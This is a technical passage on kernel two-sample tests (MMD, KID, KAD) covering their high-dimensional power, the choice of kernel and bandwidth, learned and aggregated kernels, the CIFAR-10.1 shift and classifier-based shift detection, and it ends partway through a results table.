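Yan and Zhang (2022) prove in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* that, for the usual kernels, this first approximation is zero exactly when the two distributions have the same mean (Δμ = 0) and the same total variance (tr Σ). All other differences between the distributions contribute only smaller corrections.

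Zhu and Shao (2021), in *Interpoint distance based two sample tests in high dimension*, analyse how this affects the permutation test when the coordinates far outnumber the points. They consider MMD with Gaussian and Laplace kernels and the energy distance, a relative of MMD that uses Euclidean distance in place of a kernel. These tests reach full power if the mean or variance differences, averaged over the coordinates, do not shrink to zero. Variance differences keep their signs in the average, so increases in some coordinates can cancel decreases in others. If both averages are small enough, the tests lose much of their power. If the samples also grow, but slowly compared with the dimension, the power drops to the false-alarm rate or below.

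In one of Zhu and Shao's simulations, the first distribution had 500 standard normal coordinates. In the second, a fraction of the coordinates were fair coin tosses worth +1 or −1, which have the same mean and variance as a standard normal. With samples of 70 and 30 points, the tests based on Euclidean distance gained no power as that fraction rose. A test based on the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences coordinate by coordinate, gained power. The ℓ1 energy distance is the sum of the energy distances of the individual coordinates, so it is positive whenever any coordinate's distribution changes, but zero if only the dependence between coordinates changes. When Zhu and Shao replaced independent coin tosses with pairs of identical tosses, all of the tests did badly, including the ℓ1 test.

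Yan and Zhang let the sample size grow at various rates relative to the dimension. N is the total number of points in both samples.

| Growth of N | Differences the test can detect |
|---|---|
| slower than √d | means and total variance |
| slower than d^(3/2) | means and, if large enough, covariances |
| slower than d^(7/2) | up to the fourth moments |

They checked the second row with 50 coordinates that were either N(1, 1) or Poisson with mean 1. These distributions have the same mean and variance but different third moments. The test's power stayed close to the false-alarm rate until the sample size approached 50^(3/2), or about 350 points.

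For 2,048 coordinates, a common size for image features, √d is 45 and d^(3/2) is about 93,000, so an evaluation with a thousand or so points falls in the range where covariance differences may or may not be detectable. The rates leave out constants, and the theory assumes that no single direction dominates the variance, which real features need not satisfy. They still give a useful prediction about the bandwidth. When two distributions have equal means and equal total variance but different covariances, a narrower Gaussian kernel has more power. For a pure shift in the mean, neither the kernel nor the bandwidth affects power in the limit. (Both results apply to bandwidths that stay in proportion to √d.)

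### A shift, a contraction and a rotation

In 2026, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured what KID and KAD can detect on actual features, which these theorems do not establish. They used five feature spaces. CLaMP 2 computed 768 features from each of 23,636 folk tunes in symbolic notation. VGGish (128 features) and PANNs (2,048) processed about 2,000 audio clips in eight genres. Inception computed 2,048 features per image on images from two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

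In each run they drew two separate samples of 780 items from the same collection, left the first alone and altered the second in one known way. (780 is the size of the smallest genre in their symbolic music data.) Let r be the square root of the total variance, a measure of the cloud's radius. The alterations at the weak setting were:

1. a mean shift, which moves every point by 0.1r in one random direction;
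2. a contraction, which moves every point 10% of the way towards the mean;
3. a rotation, which turns the cloud slightly about its mean.

A rotation preserves the mean, the total variance and the variance along each principal axis, but it changes where those axes point. To make the shift, contraction and rotation comparable, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski matched them by 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is 0.1r for both the shift and the contraction. For the rotation they computed a lower bound, which was 1.07 to 1.37 times that distance, so the rotated sample is at least as far from the original as the shifted one.

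They then ran a permutation test with each default kernel, using 500 shuffles and a 5% false-alarm rate. The table gives the number of runs in which each test was significant. The last column is for a Gaussian kernel with σ² set to 0.05 times the median squared distance, so σ is less than a quarter of the median distance.

| Change | Features | Gaussian, median bandwidth (KAD) | Cubic (KID) | Narrow Gaussian |
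|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | music and audio | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Mean shift | CIFAR-10 images | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Contraction | music and audio | 20/20 | 0–3/20 | 20/20 (PANNs) |
| Contraction | CIFAR-10 images | 20/20 | 4/20 | 20/20 |
| Rotation | music and audio | 1–4/20 | 0–2/20 | 20/20 |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 images | 3/20 | 3/20 | 26/50 |

Both default kernels detected every shift and almost no rotations. On STL-10, each found the rotation in 2 of 20 runs. Unaltered samples set off a false alarm in at most 3 of 20 runs, so the rotation counts are hard to tell from chance. Twenty runs give imprecise estimates (3 detections in 20 are compatible with a true power from 5% to 36%), but the gap between the shift and the rotation is far larger than that. The gap remained in a stricter comparison, in which the researchers weakened the rotation until the lower bound on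 its distance equalled the distance of the shift. The median-bandwidth kernel then found the rotation in 1 of 20 runs with CLaMP 2 features, 4 with VGGish and 0 with PANNs.

Most papers report KID or KAD without a statistical test. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski therefore also expressed the changes in these metrics in units of the standard deviation between random splits of the real data. The shift raised both metrics by 9 to 29 units, and the rotation changed them by less than one. The contraction raised KAD by 6 to 20 units but changed KID by no more than about one.

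### Why only the Gaussian kernel detects the contraction

The expansions of MMD² give the size of each signal. The median heuristic sets σ² close to 2V, where V is the total variance. At that bandwidth, the wide-kernel terms for the mean and the covariance are all multiplied by the same extra factor of about 0.61. For roughly Gaussian features and a change of strength s (0.1 above), MMD² divided by this factor is as follows.

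| Change | What differs | MMD² / 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | ‖Δμ‖² = s²V | s²/2 |
| Contraction | total variance falls by about 2sV | about s²/4 |
| Rotation | covariance only, ‖ΔΣ‖ at most about 2s‖Σ‖ | at most about s²/(2D) |

Here D = V²/‖Σ‖² is the effective number of directions over which the variance spreads. It equals d when every direction has the same variance, and 1 when a single direction has all of it. The contraction's signal is about half the size of the shift's. The rotation's signal is at least D times smaller than the shift's, because the total variance term drops out and only the matrix term remains. The test's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to n, so the rotation needs at least D times as many points as the shift to reach the same ratio.

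In the exact expansion given earlier, the cubic kernel's MMD² has a term for the second-moment matrix but none for total variance. The Gaussian kernel does detect changes in total variance, and when a cloud contracts evenly, the square of that change is D times the squared change in the covariance matrix. The Gaussian kernel depends on distances, which all shrink within a contracting cloud, whereas the cubic kernel depends on inner products, and two independent draws from a cloud centred on zero have an average inner product of zero however wide the cloud is.

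Results on real music collections are consistent with this account. For fifteen pairs of genre subsets, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that the ratio of median-bandwidth MMD² to ‖Δμ‖²/σ² was always between 0.64 and 0.67. With KAD's default kernel, MMD² was therefore close to a rescaled squared distance between means for these pairs. In a regression that split the statistic between location and spread, spread received less than 2% of the weight at the median bandwidth, about 12% with the cubic kernel, and 58–66% with very narrow Gaussian kernels. The exact shares are uncertain because location and spread were strongly correlated across the pairs.

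### More samples, narrower kernels and another distance

A larger sample makes up for the weak signal, at least with the Gaussian kernel. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski repeated the rotation test on CIFAR-10 features with up to 20,000 images in each sample, using the rotation with exactly the same transport distance as the shift.

| Images per side | Gaussian, median bandwidth | Cubic | Narrow Gaussian |
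|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 3/20 | 2/20 | 5/20 |
| 2,500 | 3/20 | 0/20 | 20/20 |
| 5,000 | 17/20 | 1/20 | 20/20 |
| 10,000 | 10/10 | 2/10 | 10/10 |
| 20,000 | 5/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 |

The median-bandwidth kernel detects the rotation reliably once the sample reaches 10,000 images, about thirteen times its original size. The cubic kernel never detects it reliably. It succeeded in 2 of 5 runs at 20,000 images, which might be the start of a recovery, but five runs are too few to say. Ten thousand images are easy to get for CIFAR-10, but a single genre of folk tunes may have fewer than a thousand pieces. Each test also takes longer with more data, from under a second at 780 images to about a minute and a half at 10,000.

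Narrowing the Gaussian kernel can improve detection without extra data. In music and audio, setting σ² to 0.05–0.1 times the median squared distance raised detection of the weak rotation to 18–20 of 20 runs, and the kernel still detected every mean shift. This agrees with Yan and Zhang's prediction about covariance differences. At 0.01 times the median squared distance, however, the kernel detected the mean shift in at most 4 of 20 runs, because almost every point is then similar only to itself.

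Narrowing the bandwidth worked less well on image features, where the best Gaussian bandwidth found the rotation in 26 of 50 runs. Changing the distance worked better. The kernel exp(−‖x − y‖₁/s), which uses the ℓ1 distance with the scale s at its median, detected the rotation on CIFAR-10 features in all 20 runs, while the same formula with the Euclidean distance detected it in only 5. This fits Zhu and Shao's result, since a rotation mixes the coordinates and can change the distribution of each one. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski also varied the smoothness and tails of their kernels, but none of these variants matched the ℓ1 kernel. When they first projected the features onto their leading 64 or 256 principal components, the ℓ1 kernel lost its advantage (2 and 5 of 20 runs). A test that combines several kernels found the rotation in at least 90% of runs in every space without requiring the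 right kernel to be chosen beforehand, but it took about 16 times as long.

The effective dimension of a feature space partly predicts whether the median-bandwidth kernel will miss a shift. In a sixth feature space, from a music model applied outside its usual domain, the effective dimension was only 11, and the kernel detected the weak rotation in all 20 runs. Yet with the Inception features reduced to 16 principal components, which had an effective dimension of 12.8, the same kernel detected it in only 4 of 20. This may be because the variance is spread almost evenly across those 16 components, so rotating the data hardly changes its distribution.

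Random rotations are an artificial test, and actual generators differ from their data in more specific ways. In seven pairs of models and reference data, the five leading directions of the covariance difference accounted for 40–87% of its squared size. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski therefore also ran tests that altered only the leading principal components. When they rotated the top two within their plane, the median-bandwidth Gaussian kernel detected the change in 4 to 7 of 50 runs on CLaMP 2, PANNs and CIFAR-10 features, and the cubic kernel in 0 to 2. When they stretched the first component by 30%, the Gaussian kernel detected the change in 40 to 50 of 50 runs, and the cubic kernel in 0 to 8.

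### Missing modes

Generative models are known to leave out part of the data, such as one kind of image. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski imitated this by sorting each collection into ten clusters and removing half of the largest one. The default kernels detected the removal because it shifted the sample mean. When the researchers subtracted this shift, both defaults missed the removal, with at most 4 detections in 50 runs on music and audio features.

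The narrow kernel did better at first, partly because the researchers replaced the deleted items by drawing again from the rest of the sample, which left duplicates in 8–10% of it. With duplicates alone and no cluster removed, the narrow-kernel test detected a difference in every run. When the replacements were fresh items from the same collection, its detections fell to 34 of 50 runs in CLaMP 2, 15 of 50 in PANNs and 2 of 20 in VGGish. Detection was harder still in a second design, which removed half of whichever cluster moved the mean least. No test, including the one that combines several kernels, detected this loss in more than 7 of 50 runs in any of the five spaces.

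Moving every item 10% of the way towards the centre of its own cluster reduces variety within clusters. The Gaussian kernels detected this change in at least 19 of 20 runs, and the cubic kernel in at most 2.

*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) found that KID can detect missing classes, which at first seems to contradict its weakness on missing modes. On samples of 200 CIFAR-10 images, using 128 principal components of their Inception features, KID detected the removal of two of the ten classes with 88% power. With half of the 200 classes missing from a larger image collection, its power was 82%. But Chen did not remove the shift in the mean that dropping classes causes, and a classifier's features have very different means for different classes. Both studies fit the view that KID detects a missing class because the mean moves. KID could miss a generator that dropped several classes whose effects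 on the mean cancelled out.

The two studies agree on changes in spread. With the same sample size, Chen found that KID detected a 5% contraction with only 6% power, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate, but detected a shift in the leading principal component with 97% power. In a smaller setting, with 100 dimensions and 100 points per sample, KID's power stayed below 25% for contractions of 5% to 25%.

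Chen also points out that MMD discards information about changes in spread. Take the average similarity within the real sample and within the generated one, and compare each with the value expected under random shuffling. A shift in the mean raises both above that value. In high dimensions, a contraction raises the similarity within the contracted sample and lowers it within the other. MMD² is a weighted sum of these two deviations, so they largely cancel. Taking their difference instead avoids the cancellation, and its sign indicates whether the generated sample is too narrow or too wide. In Chen's experiment on a change of spread, three statistics built on such differences had a combined power of 84%, compared with 7% for the corresponding three built on sums. This does not conflict with the Gaussian kernel's 20 out of 20 at 780 points, because Chen's contraction was weak and the samples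 were small.

### Rankings that change with the kernel

Noise can score as well as real photographs on KID. Chen started from 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until their Inception features had the same mean and covariance as those of a reference set of real photographs. The results were still unrecognisable to a human viewer. Yet their KID against the reference was −0.00005, compared with 0.00001 for a fresh set of real photographs, both essentially zero. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), an older metric that compares only means and covariances, was 24.7 for the noise and 58.6 for the real photographs, where lower is better. A generator would not produce such images by accident, since Chen optimised them against the same reference set used for scoring, but they show that a KID near zero does not prove that images are good. KID also compares third moments, which the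 adjustment left free, and it still did not detect the difference.

Changing the kernel can also reverse the ranking of two generators. O'Bray and colleagues raised this concern in 2022 for models that generate graphs (networks of nodes and links), whose output researchers also score with MMD. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, who summarise that work as finding that the evaluation depended on the kernel and its parameters, found the same problem in music generation. They compared two systems, MusicGen and Stable Audio, with real clips in 20 random subsamples each. On VGGish features, the median-bandwidth kernel placed Stable Audio closer to the real clips in 19 of the 20 subsamples and the cubic kernel did so in 18, but the narrow kernel placed MusicGen closer in all 20. The comparison includes no listeners' judgements, so it cannot show which order is right.

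Other work from 2026 also casts doubt on KAD. Jeong found, according to Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, that KAD's value depends on which version of the PANNs network computes the features and on how the software calculates the median. Jeong also found that contaminating the features along a single direction barely moved KAD from its noise level, which resembles the results for changes in the leading components. Biswas and Villemoes found that listeners' ratings of compressed audio agreed better with the Fréchet Audio Distance, the audio version of FID, than with MMD.

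The default metrics can still tell a generator from real data. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski ran ten comparisons involving actual models, both default kernels detected a difference every time with 780 samples per side. In the units used above, the gap between a model and its data was 48 to 744 standard deviations, so a shape difference the size of the weak rotation would be too small to notice beside it. The choice of kernel matters more when models are closely matched, or when a paper claims that a change improved variety specifically. As a rough check on what remains once the means agree, the researchers centred each sample and tested again. For one music model against its training data, the test then detected a difference in 0 of 50 runs with the cubic kernel, 25 with the median-bandwidth kernel and 50 with the narrow kernel. They describe these counts as descriptive only. Centring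 makes the means of the two actual samples exactly equal, but not those of the shuffled samples used to set the threshold, so the test is biased against finding a difference.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski caution that their rejection counts measure statistical sensitivity. A kernel may easily detect a change that people cannot hear or see, and miss one that is obvious to a listener. Their alterations were controlled probes, not models of how generators fail. Two of their five feature spaces come from the same network, and they did not test learned kernels. They recommend that anyone who reports a kernel distance also state the sample size and the kinds of change the kernel can detect at that size.

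## CIFAR-10 and its re-collected test set: choosing the kernel

The rotations and contractions in the last section were artificial, but CIFAR-10 also offers an example of a natural change whose form is unknown. Years after the original dataset of small photographs in ten classes was collected, researchers gathered a second test set, CIFAR-10.1, to imitate the first. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 make more errors on the new set, although people do not seem to find its images harder. An MMD test with a Gaussian kernel usually fails to tell the two sets apart, even when the bandwidth is chosen to distinguish them, while a test with a kernel learned from some of the images usually succeeds.

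### A copy that classifiers find harder

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points on the new images for a broad range of deep networks. A larger study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), found drops of 3 to 15 points. The best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and that of a standard VGG network from 93.0% to 84.9%.

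The researchers had tried hard to avoid such a gap. They took the new images from the same larger collection as the originals, where every image is filed under a search keyword, and matched the original mix of keywords. One researcher selected the images, as students had done for the original set, and a second reviewed the selection. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

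Sampling error was only about 1.2 points, too small to explain the drop in accuracy on the new test set. The most heavily tuned recent models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning on the old test set had inflated its scores. Nine graduate students who labelled the hardest images from both sets were 0.8 points more accurate on the new ones. Recht and colleagues suspect that small variations in how people select images caused the drop.

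They also trained networks to tell which set an image came from, using 1,600 images from each set for training and 400 from each for testing. The best of four networks was right 53.1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.6% to 56.6%, so they could not rule out chance performance. If the classifiers had not adapted to the old test images, their loss of accuracy shows that the joint distribution of images and labels has changed. It does not show whether the distribution of images alone has changed, which an MMD test on unlabelled images can examine.

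### Six tests on the same images

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, compared six tests on the two sets. They fitted each test's adjustable parts on 1,000 images from each set, then ran the test on 1,031 other images from each, using all 2,031 images of CIFAR-10.1. The table gives the share of runs in which each test reported a difference, averaged over ten repetitions, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

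| Test | What it learns from the first 1,000 images per set | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, deep kernel | a neural network inside the kernel | 0.744 |
| Mean embedding test | a few points at which to compare the mean embeddings | 0.588 |
| Classifier, average score | a classifier that separates the two sets | 0.529 |
| Classifier, accuracy | the same | 0.452 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | the bandwidth | 0.316 |
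| Smooth characteristic function test | a few frequencies at which to compare the distributions | 0.171 |

All six rates are well above the 5% expected if nothing had changed. Recht and colleagues had tried essentially the same accuracy-based classifier test. It missed the difference in more than half of the runs, even with over twice as many test images, so it is not surprising that they found no difference.

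Part of the difference might come from the mix of classes, since about 8% of the new set were ships, against 10% of the original. But with 1,031 images per side, even a test using a perfect ship classifier would detect that gap only about a third of the time, so the deep kernel must have detected other differences too. All ten repetitions split the same 2,031 new images, so they measure how reliably a test detects a difference in this particular collection.

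### What sets a test's power

Take n points in each sample, and let v be the standard deviation of the MMD² estimate multiplied by √n. When the two distributions differ, v normally settles to a constant as n grows, and the estimate is approximately normal around the true MMD². The threshold for n times the estimate also settles to a constant, r. Together these facts give

power ≈ Φ(√n · MMD²/v − r/(√n · v)),

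where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first term grows with √n and the second shrinks, so for large samples the best kernel is roughly the one with the largest ratio J = MMD²/v. A kernel with twice the ratio needs about a quarter of the data. Sutherland and colleagues proposed maximising J in 2017, and Liu and colleagues adopted it.

Maximising MMD² itself can select the wrong kernel. Multiplying a kernel by 100 multiplies both MMD² and v by 100, so the test doesn't change. The problem remains when every kernel has the same height. For N(0, 1) against N(1, 1), the pair used in the first section, MMD² is 18 times as large at a bandwidth of 1 as at a bandwidth of 10. But J is 0.34 at a bandwidth of 1 and 0.35 at a bandwidth of 10, so the wider kernel is at least as good.

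Liu and colleagues compared training objectives for one deep kernel on four other datasets. Average power was 0.76 when they trained the kernel to maximise J, 0.65 when they trained it to maximise MMD², and 0.60 when they took its features from a classifier trained to separate the samples.

### How the deep kernel works

A Gaussian kernel has the same round shape everywhere in the space, which can be a handicap. In the Blob dataset, a standard two-dimensional test case, both distributions consist of nine clusters on a 3 × 3 grid with the same centres, but in the second distribution the two coordinates are correlated within most clusters, and the direction of the correlation varies from cluster to cluster. No single bandwidth suits all of these differences. A kernel that could stretch in different directions in different clusters would distinguish the distributions with less data.

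The deep kernel gets this flexibility from a neural network φ that turns each input into a feature vector:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The similarity of two images ranges from ε q(x, y) when their features are far apart to q(x, y) when their features coincide. For the CIFAR images, φ has four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Gradient steps jointly adjust the network, both bandwidths and ε to increase the estimate of J on the training images.

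The factor q, together with a positive ε, makes the kernel characteristic however badly the network is trained. A kernel that used only the features could not distinguish two inputs that the network maps to the same vector, so it would be characteristic only if the network mapped different inputs to different vectors. The factor q also keeps the kernel from treating very distant inputs as similar.

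A classifier test is almost a special case of this method. Liu and colleagues show that the distance of a classifier's accuracy from 50% equals the MMD under a kernel that records only whether the classifier assigns both points to the first sample. The accuracy of 53.1% above is therefore an MMD of 0.031. This kernel ignores the classifier's confidence, which makes the estimate noisier. Training also fixes the classifier's whole decision function, whereas for the deep kernel it fixes only how similarity is measured, and the test images then determine the witness function.

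### Why the data must be split

Choosing a kernel and testing with it on the same data produces too many false alarms, because some kernel in a large family will pick up an accidental difference between two samples from the same distribution. If twenty candidate kernels gave independent tests, at least one would exceed its own 5% threshold 64% of the time even when the distributions were identical. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that a test with a kernel chosen this way rejects "far too often". A valid permutation test on the same data would have to retrain the kernel after every shuffle, which is usually too slow for a neural network. Liu and colleagues instead train the kernel on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest, so the kernel is fixed before the test begins and the usual guarantee on false alarms applies.

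Using some of the data to choose the kernel leaves fewer points for the test. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate of J converges to its true value across a family of kernels, so with enough training data the chosen kernel approaches the best one in the family. By their analysis, the ideal number of training points grows slightly faster than N^(3/4), where N is the total number of points, so the share used for training should shrink as N grows. The formula contains unknown constants and gives little help with a few hundred points. If the training part is too small, the kernel overfits to it and the test has low power, though its false-alarm rate stays correct.

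*Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) uses all the data both to choose the kernel and to run the test. The method finds the best combination of a fixed set of base kernels, then corrects the test threshold to account for choosing the kernel on the same data. In experiments, it had higher power than data splitting at the same false-alarm rate.

### Combining kernels instead of choosing one

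Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, avoid choosing a single kernel. Their test, MMDAgg, runs an MMD test on the full data at each of many bandwidths and reports a difference if any of these tests finds one. Each test uses a stricter threshold, so that the probability of any false alarm stays at 5% at every sample size. In their experiments, they combined up to 12,000 kernels without losing power, although each kernel adds computing time. MMDAgg is the combined test that found the rotations in the previous section.

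MMDAgg also has a guarantee on power. If the difference between two densities in d dimensions has smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the smallest difference that the test reliably detects shrinks with the total sample size N as N^(−2s/(4s+d)), up to a very slowly growing factor. Apart from that factor, no test can do better in the worst case. With s = 1, doubling the data shrinks the detectable difference by 24% in one dimension, but by only 0.05% in the 3,072 dimensions of raw CIFAR-10 images. Real images occupy a small part of that space, so a test may do much better on them, but the guarantee doesn't cover this.

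Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, merge the kernels into one statistic before testing. In its simplest form the statistic is

(1/c) log( average over kernels of exp(c · MMD²) ),

which is close to the average of the MMD² estimates when c is small and close to their maximum when c is large. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) points out two problems with a plain maximum. It rises as kernels are added, whether or not they are relevant, and the scale of MMD² varies with the bandwidth. Biggs and colleagues therefore use a soft maximum and also normalise each estimate. A single permutation test then sets the threshold. Because every shuffle recomputes the whole statistic, the threshold already allows for the chance that some kernel looks good by luck.

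The kernels in MMD-FUSE may depend on the data, as long as they do not depend on which sample each point came from. This allows a bandwidth computed from the pooled points, or a deep kernel trained on them without sample labels, but rules out a kernel trained to separate the two samples, like that of Liu and colleagues. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) applies the same soft maximum to NAMMD, the norm-adaptive version of MMD.

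*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) compared these approaches over 1,000 repetitions. The table gives the power on Blob with 270 points per sample, and on handwritten digits (MNIST) with 200 images per sample. For MNIST, one sample contains all ten digits and the other lacks 4, 6 and 8.

| Test | Blob | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, median bandwidth | 0.07 | 0.08 |
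| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth chosen on half the data | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth chosen on extra data | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| MMDAgg | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| New test by English and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The median heuristic fails on Blob because the distributions differ inside clusters about a sixth of a unit wide, far below the median distance. Its power was no better with 360 points. Splitting the data helps on Blob, but combining kernels on the full data helps far more. On the digits, both combined tests beat even the Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth was chosen using 200 extra images per side, so one well-chosen Gaussian bandwidth is not always enough.

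The new test builds a random path from one sample to the other by mixing pairs of points and adding noise, without using MMD. If the distributions are the same, the path looks the same in reverse, so the test compares the path at two mirrored times. It needs no training, and its false-alarm rate is exact. It is slower than a kernel test because the comparison requires numerical integration. English and colleagues ran it only on these two benchmarks, in 2 and 49 dimensions.

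### More images from the larger set

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, but the 2020 experiment used only 2,031 of them because it kept the two samples equal in size. Equal sizes simplified the theory behind the power formula. Wei and colleagues extended the theory to unequal samples and derived a version of J for them, in which each sample's contribution to the variance shrinks as that sample grows. They trained a deep kernel on 1,000 CIFAR-10.1 images and tested on the remaining 1,031, as before, but used one, two or four times as many CIFAR-10 images at both stages. Power rose from 0.71 to 0.96 and then to 1.

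The experiment does not separate the benefit of a better-trained kernel from that of a larger test sample. Even with unlimited CIFAR-10 images, the noise from the 1,031 new images would remain. Still, someone checking for distribution shift often has plenty of source data and little target data, and this method avoids discarding most of the source data.

### Altered images that a Gaussian kernel missed

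An adversarially altered image contains small, deliberate changes that make a classifier mislabel it. Carlini and Wagner reported in 2017 that an MMD test could not distinguish such images from natural ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment with a fixed Gaussian kernel and got the same result. They then detected the alterations with a kernel on the features of a classifier trained on natural images.

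They give three reasons for the earlier failure. A Gaussian kernel on pixels is a poor measure of image similarity, and earlier researchers had not optimised its bandwidth for power. Altered images may also depend on one another, for example when several come from the same photograph, and a permutation test assumes independent points.

The first two reasons explain missed detections, while the third concerns false alarms. Dependence among the data pushes the false alarm rate above 5%, which makes a rejection hard to trust. Gao and colleagues corrected for this by replacing shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies the data's contributions to the test statistic by correlated random weights. Monitoring data can have the same problem when one patient or camera supplies many images.

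### What a better kernel cannot fix

A learned kernel can still miss differences, because it can only be tuned to those that appear in its training split. For example, training cannot tune it to a rare new kind of image that is absent from the first thousand. The safeguard q keeps the kernel characteristic, but as in the fast-ripple example, a characteristic kernel can still give a clear difference an MMD far below the noise.

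Learning the kernel also helps little when the distributions differ only slightly in every representation. Liu and colleagues tested four measurements from simulated particle collisions, and these measurements barely indicate whether a collision produced a Higgs boson.

| Samples | Deep kernel | Optimised Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 5,000 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
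| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The deep kernel has no significant advantage here, and both kernels need thousands of points. Even on CIFAR-10.1, the deep kernel missed the difference in about a quarter of runs. Wei and colleagues eliminated the misses by using more data with the same type of kernel.

Using features from an existing network avoids the need for a large training split, but it works only if the shift changes those features. The noise images in the last section are an extreme case where this fails, because their Inception features imitated those of photographs. A kernel trained on one past shift has a similar weakness. It may detect the same shift again from fewer images, but it has no particular sensitivity to a different one. Retraining it takes a sample of the new data, and a hospital with a few hundred new scans may not have enough to set some aside.

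## Image classifiers under simulated shifts

Learning a kernel uses up target data, but a classifier being monitored is already a trained network. A test can compare its outputs on old and new images instead of comparing the images. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared this approach with six alternatives by altering test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs) in known ways, then counting how often each method detected the change. Later studies of medical images adopted this design.

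### The pipeline

An MNIST image has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and kernel tests lose power when most coordinates carry no signal. Rabanser and colleagues therefore reduce each image to a few numbers before testing.

1. Fit a reduction method on source training images.
2. Apply it to held-out source images and to a sample of 10 to 10,000 images from the altered test set.
3. Run a two-sample test on the reduced data at a 5% false-alarm rate.
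4. Repeat with five random splits of the data and record how often the test reports a difference.

Principal components, random projections and an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it) each reduced an image to 32 numbers. The researchers tried the autoencoder with both trained and random weights. The label classifier gave either ten class probabilities or a single predicted label. The other two options were raw pixels and a classifier trained to separate the two samples.

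For every representation with several numbers per image, they ran an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel and, as a simpler alternative, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each number separately. A KS test finds the threshold at which the share of points below it differs most between the two samples. With K numbers there are K tests, so each uses a stricter significance level of 5%/K to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less. Because exact MMD is slow on large samples, they ran it on at most 1,000 images.

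The shifts were Gaussian noise, geometric changes (rotation, translation and zoom), adversarial alterations, the removal of images from one class, and combinations of these. Each affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images.

### Why classifier outputs work

The idea of testing a classifier's outputs came from Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, who proved that it works for label shift. Because label shift leaves the images within each class unchanged, a fixed classifier still confuses each true class with each other class at the old rates. The share of images with predicted label ŷ is therefore

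q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) q(y),

where q(y) is the new share of true class y. The rates p(ŷ | y) form the classifier's confusion matrix. If this matrix is invertible, and every class in the new data also occurs in the training data, two different mixes of true labels can never produce the same mix of predictions. The true labels have then shifted exactly when the predicted labels have.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate for this test to work. Suppose it flags 80% of pneumonia scans and 10% of healthy ones. When the share of pneumonia cases rises from 10% to 20%, the share of flagged scans rises from 17% to 24%. The classifier's errors shrink the change from ten points to seven, but they would hide it completely only if the classifier flagged sick and healthy patients at the same rate. On MNIST, Lipton and colleagues found that the test performed nearly as well as one with access to the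 true labels.

The proof covers only label shift. Rabanser and colleagues found that class probabilities also worked well for other shifts, probably because noise or rotation changes the classifier's confidence even when its predicted label stays the same. With 1,000 images, tests on the probabilities detected 70% of shifts, compared with 46% for a test on the predicted labels.

### What the tests detected

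The table gives the share of runs, over all simulated shifts on both datasets, in which each test detected a difference with 1,000 images.

| Representation | KS tests | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Principal components | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Random projections | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Autoencoder, random weights | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Autoencoder, trained | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Class probabilities | 0.70 | 0.50 |

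The averages include some shifts that barely change the images, so they are useful for comparing methods but do not show the power against any particular shift. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that the one-dimensional tests performed about as well as MMD despite the strict correction. On class probabilities, the one-dimensional tests did much better. A confident classifier's probabilities lie close to 0 or 1, so its outputs for two images from different classes are about 1.4 apart, and the median heuristic sets the kernel bandwidth to about that distance. At that bandwidth, a drop in confidence from 0.999 to 0.98 hardly changes the kernel's value. KS tests depend only on the order of the values, so they can detect a small drop if it is consistent.

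The choice of bandwidth may also have weakened MMD. Rabanser and colleagues write the kernel as exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ) and set σ to the median distance, whereas the usual rule sets it to the square of that distance. Without the square, the kernel's values depend on the units of the data. If typical images lie 10 units apart, their similarity is exp(−10), about 0.00005, so each image is similar to almost nothing except itself.

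The results by type of shift, again with 1,000 images, use the best representation for each test. Each entry covers 30 runs.

| Shift | KS on class probabilities | MMD on random-weight autoencoder |
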